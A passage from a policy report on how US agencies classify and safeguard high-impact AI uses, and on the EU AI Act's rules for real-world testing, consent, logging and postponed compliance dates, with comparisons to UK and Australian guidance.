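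FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that agencies across the government decided 110 AI uses were not high-impact, even though the memo presumes they are. That is about one for every four uses they classed as high-impact. Many agencies argued that the AI wasn't the "principal basis" for a decision. Some of these reclassifications are probably right, since an assistant that tidies up emails doesn't need an appeals process.

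Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether AI is the principal basis for a decision. With the benefits model, for example, a caseworker makes the final decision on each flagged application, so the agency could call the caseworker's judgement the principal basis. Yet nobody would have investigated the applicant without the flag. Friedler thinks it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That test would cover more systems, including some that hardly matter, but it would leave less room for argument.

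### Later inventories and audits

The VA had not classified its two general chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, as high-impact. *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), by the VA's inspector general, examined how staff used them. U.S. Medicine reports that of 135 prompts staff had shared on an internal site, 79 were clinical, and 56 of those were for clinical notes. Staff chose which prompts to share, so the proportion of all prompts that were clinical could be quite different. But the sample shows that staff were using the tools for medical work without the safeguards for high-impact AI. According to FedScoop, the department's AI leaders had put fast access ahead of "safeguards deemed impractical".

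The Small Business Administration (SBA) published its first inventory in March 2026, although requirements to publish one had been in development since 2020. Officials told GAO (2026) that they couldn't determine why earlier inventories were missing, and cited poor documentation and staff turnover. The agency reported no high-impact uses. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that in September the agency's inspector general found an unlisted pilot that looked for fraud in pandemic loans. Managers said the pilot wasn't high-impact, even though it could flag people's loans as fraudulent and the memo lists fraud detection as a presumed high-impact use.

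The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) was using Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people from photographs, before it had finished the impact assessment, FedScoop reported in January. DHS finally updated its inventory in July, more than three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that the department had filled in most of the missing fields, but also made some puzzling changes:

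- Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a licence-plate tool back to "pilot", although DHS had dated its operation from September 2025. ICE also deleted the entries about its safeguards, all of which had read "in-progress".
- Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers and erased its safeguard entries without giving a reason. Unless it published the reason elsewhere, this falls short of OMB's rule that agencies must justify such decisions publicly.
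- ICE listed a translation tool for immigration interviews as deployed since June 2025. The January inventory had described it as not yet deployed.
- ICE retired its "Hurricane Score", which had rated people from one to five since 2019 on how likely they were to abscond.

The last change may mean the rules worked, but DHS didn't explain why it dropped the score. The department also upgraded one airport-screening tool to high-impact and described its safeguards.

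Two later policies could weaken the practices further. In August the government's personnel office advised that AI used to help evaluate job applicants is probably not high-impact (Alder, 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*). A DHS directive that took effect in September lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including its ban on improper large-scale surveillance. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) quotes the campaigner Tom Bowman: "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule". The directive requires waivers to be consistent with the law and government-wide policy, so OMB's conditions should still protect the seven practices, but they may not protect prohibitions that DHS wrote itself.

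Staff shortages are another obstacle. An IT official at the Department of Agriculture said cuts had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). An agency without enough staff can't properly provide the human oversight that the memo requires for high-impact AI.

### Testing on the public under EU law

The AI Act has two routes for testing a high-risk system on real people before launch. The first is a regulatory sandbox under Article 57. A provider that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith can't be fined under the Act, but remains liable for any damage. At the end, the authority writes a report that the provider can use as evidence of compliance.

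The second route, Article 60, covers tests outside a sandbox and has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*. The provider can be a company or a public authority that develops its own system, as the definition in Springlex's *Article 60 Testing of high-risk AI systems in real world conditions* makes clear. It has to do the following:

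- Get a national supervisory authority to approve its testing plan, and register the test in an EU database.
- Protect people who are vulnerable because of their age or a disability.
- Appoint qualified people to oversee the test.
- Make sure that staff can reverse or disregard the system's outputs.
- Report serious incidents, and suspend the test if it can't reduce the harm immediately.

If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law rules this out. An overworked authority could therefore approve a risky test without reviewing it. Tests in policing and migration are recorded in a part of the database that the public can't see.

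The EU and US treat real-world tests of AI in nearly opposite ways. The US exempts small pilots from most of its safeguards for high-impact AI, while the EU places extra conditions on tests because they involve people before the system is ready.

The 2026 amendment extended Article 60 to more regulated products, including medical devices such as software that reads scans. It also added Article 60a, which lets countries allow real-world tests of AI in cars, aircraft, machinery and similar products. The new article is therefore relevant to a city testing driverless buses, but not to a benefits office. Before allowing such tests, a country must adopt its own framework and notify the European Commission. Article 60a borrows most of Article 60's conditions but omits the one about reversing outputs, presumably because actions such as a car's braking can't be reversed.

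### Consent and its effect on the results

Under Article 61, people must give informed consent before they take part in a test outside a sandbox. They must be told the test's purpose and duration, any inconvenience it may cause, and how to ask for an output to be reversed. They can refuse, or withdraw later without giving a reason, and must not be disadvantaged for doing either.

Consent works well for a chatbot because anyone who declines can use the ordinary website. It works less well for welfare, because an applicant with no money for food may agree to anything the benefits office proposes, and that consent is hardly free.

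Refusals to take part can also distort the results. In the original benefits example, 50 of 1,000 applications contain errors, and the model has 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate. Suppose a tenth of the people with correct applications refuse to take part, and so do half of those with errors, perhaps because their circumstances are complicated. The test then covers 855 correct applications and 25 faulty ones. The model flags about 86 of the correct ones and 20 of the faulty ones, so its precision appears to be 19%, although it would be 30% among all applicants. The agency can correct for this if it knows the true base rate, but not if the people who refused also have different kinds of errors.

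A sandbox may be the better route for such a system because Article 61 doesn't apply there. The authority and the provider agree on suitable safeguards instead, and data protection law still applies.

Law enforcement has an exception outside the sandbox too. Police can test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, as with a camera that looks for wanted people in a crowd. But neither the test nor its outcome may have any negative effect on the people involved, and the police must delete their personal data afterwards. Officers therefore couldn't arrest someone because of a match during such a test, which makes it essentially a silent trial. The deletion rule also means that a European force relying on the exception would have to film a new crowd to test a second product. Britain's National Physical Laboratory could reuse its 2022 footage for a second product because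 it had kept the video of its volunteers.

A benefits office that looks for fraud can't use the exception unless national law also gives it the job of investigating crimes.

### Logs, monitoring and the new dates

The Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is too short for many benefits systems, because an overpayment may take a year to discover. An agency that deleted its logs after six months would lose the system's scores before it could find out which were right.

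The provider must also collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, under a written plan. An agency that uses the system must follow the provider's instructions for monitoring it. If the agency finds a serious risk, it must stop using the system and tell the provider and the authority. A provider normally has 15 days to report a serious incident. Serious incidents include breaches of fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by a model could qualify even if nobody is physically hurt.

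Most of these duties don't apply yet. The amendment moved several dates because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready:

| Rule | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Each country has a working sandbox | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk uses such as benefit screening | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
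| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities comply | 2 August 2030 | Unchanged |

The last row matters most for government. If a city starts using a welfare model in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design, the high-risk duties don't apply until August 2030. The cut-off depends on when the first unit of a product went into use, so another city could install the same unchanged product in 2029 and still benefit from the delay. The delay for unchanged models gives agencies a perverse reason to leave an old model alone when retraining might make it fairer.

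The Commission also no longer has to write a binding template for monitoring plans. It has until September 2027 to publish guidance and a voluntary template.

Agencies often lack the data on ethnicity or disability that they need to check for discrimination. The amendment could improve testing by allowing organisations that use AI, as well as those that build it, to process such data if this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. They have to restrict access to the data and delete it afterwards. The amendment doesn't require organisations that use AI to carry out these checks.

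### Guidance in the UK and Australia

Neither the UK's testing framework nor Australia's technical standard is legislation, so an agency doesn't break the law just by ignoring one of them.

The UK guidance better explains how to choose a test because it starts from the kind of system and the harm it could cause. The Australian standard is easier to audit because an auditor can ask to see the limit that triggers an alert and the name of the person who receives it, whereas "proportionate testing" can mean almost anything. The national auditor's finding about the tax office's 14 unmonitored models predates the standard, so it shows why such instructions were needed but not whether they work.

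General law can still create a duty to test. British public authorities must consider how their decisions affect equality. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not doing enough to check whether its live face recognition software was biased by race or sex. The vendor had kept its training data confidential, but the court held that this didn't relieve the force of its own duty. The ruling gives British agencies a strong reason to secure testing rights before they buy. But it came only because somebody took the police to court, and most people whom a model wrongly flags will never do that.

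### Self-assessment or outside review

Under the EU's AI Act, most high-risk government systems will not need an outside examination before launch. Among the sensitive uses the Act lists, only biometric systems such as face recognition can require an outside assessor. The vendor of a benefits model, for example, checks its own product and declares that it complies. Authorities can investigate later, and bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain the system's documentation through them. Each country decides whether its public authorities can be fined.

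Critics object that this lets an agency decide both whether the rules apply and whether it has followed them. The American record supports them, since the VA and the SBA each left out a use that their inspectors general thought was high-impact. Inspectors general work inside their agencies but have independent powers, which M-25-21's "independent reviewer" need not have. That reviewer must not have helped develop the system and must record any concerns, but the official who accepts the risk can overrule the reviewer.

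There is also a good case for keeping the rules light. Reviews take time, and a useful system helps nobody while it waits a year for approval. EU lawmakers justified the new dates partly by citing higher-than-expected compliance costs. Strict duties can also backfire, because agencies have more reason to avoid the high-impact label when it brings more work. This argument is more convincing for a small agency with high staff turnover than for DHS. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology points out that federal agencies have been working on similar practices since March 2024.

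Outsiders can also do some checking without a formal approval process. According to Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026), a 2016 French law makes the algorithms behind automated administrative decisions subject to public records requests, and officials must tell people when they use one. Canada requires a transparent risk score and impact assessment for systems that make administrative decisions. But published documents help only if someone reads them, and few applicants could spot a flawed false positive rate.

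The most useful outside check would probably be on whether agencies label their uses of AI correctly. One reviewer spending a day on each of the 110 uses that American agencies excused from the high-impact rules would finish in about six months. The reviewer's office could also examine test records for a random sample of the high-impact systems. If one in twenty of these systems had a serious gap, a sample of 45 would have about a 90% chance of including at least one. Reviewers would need the power to demand the original data and legal advice. Australia's Ombudsman investigated Robodebt without all the relevant information and cleared it.
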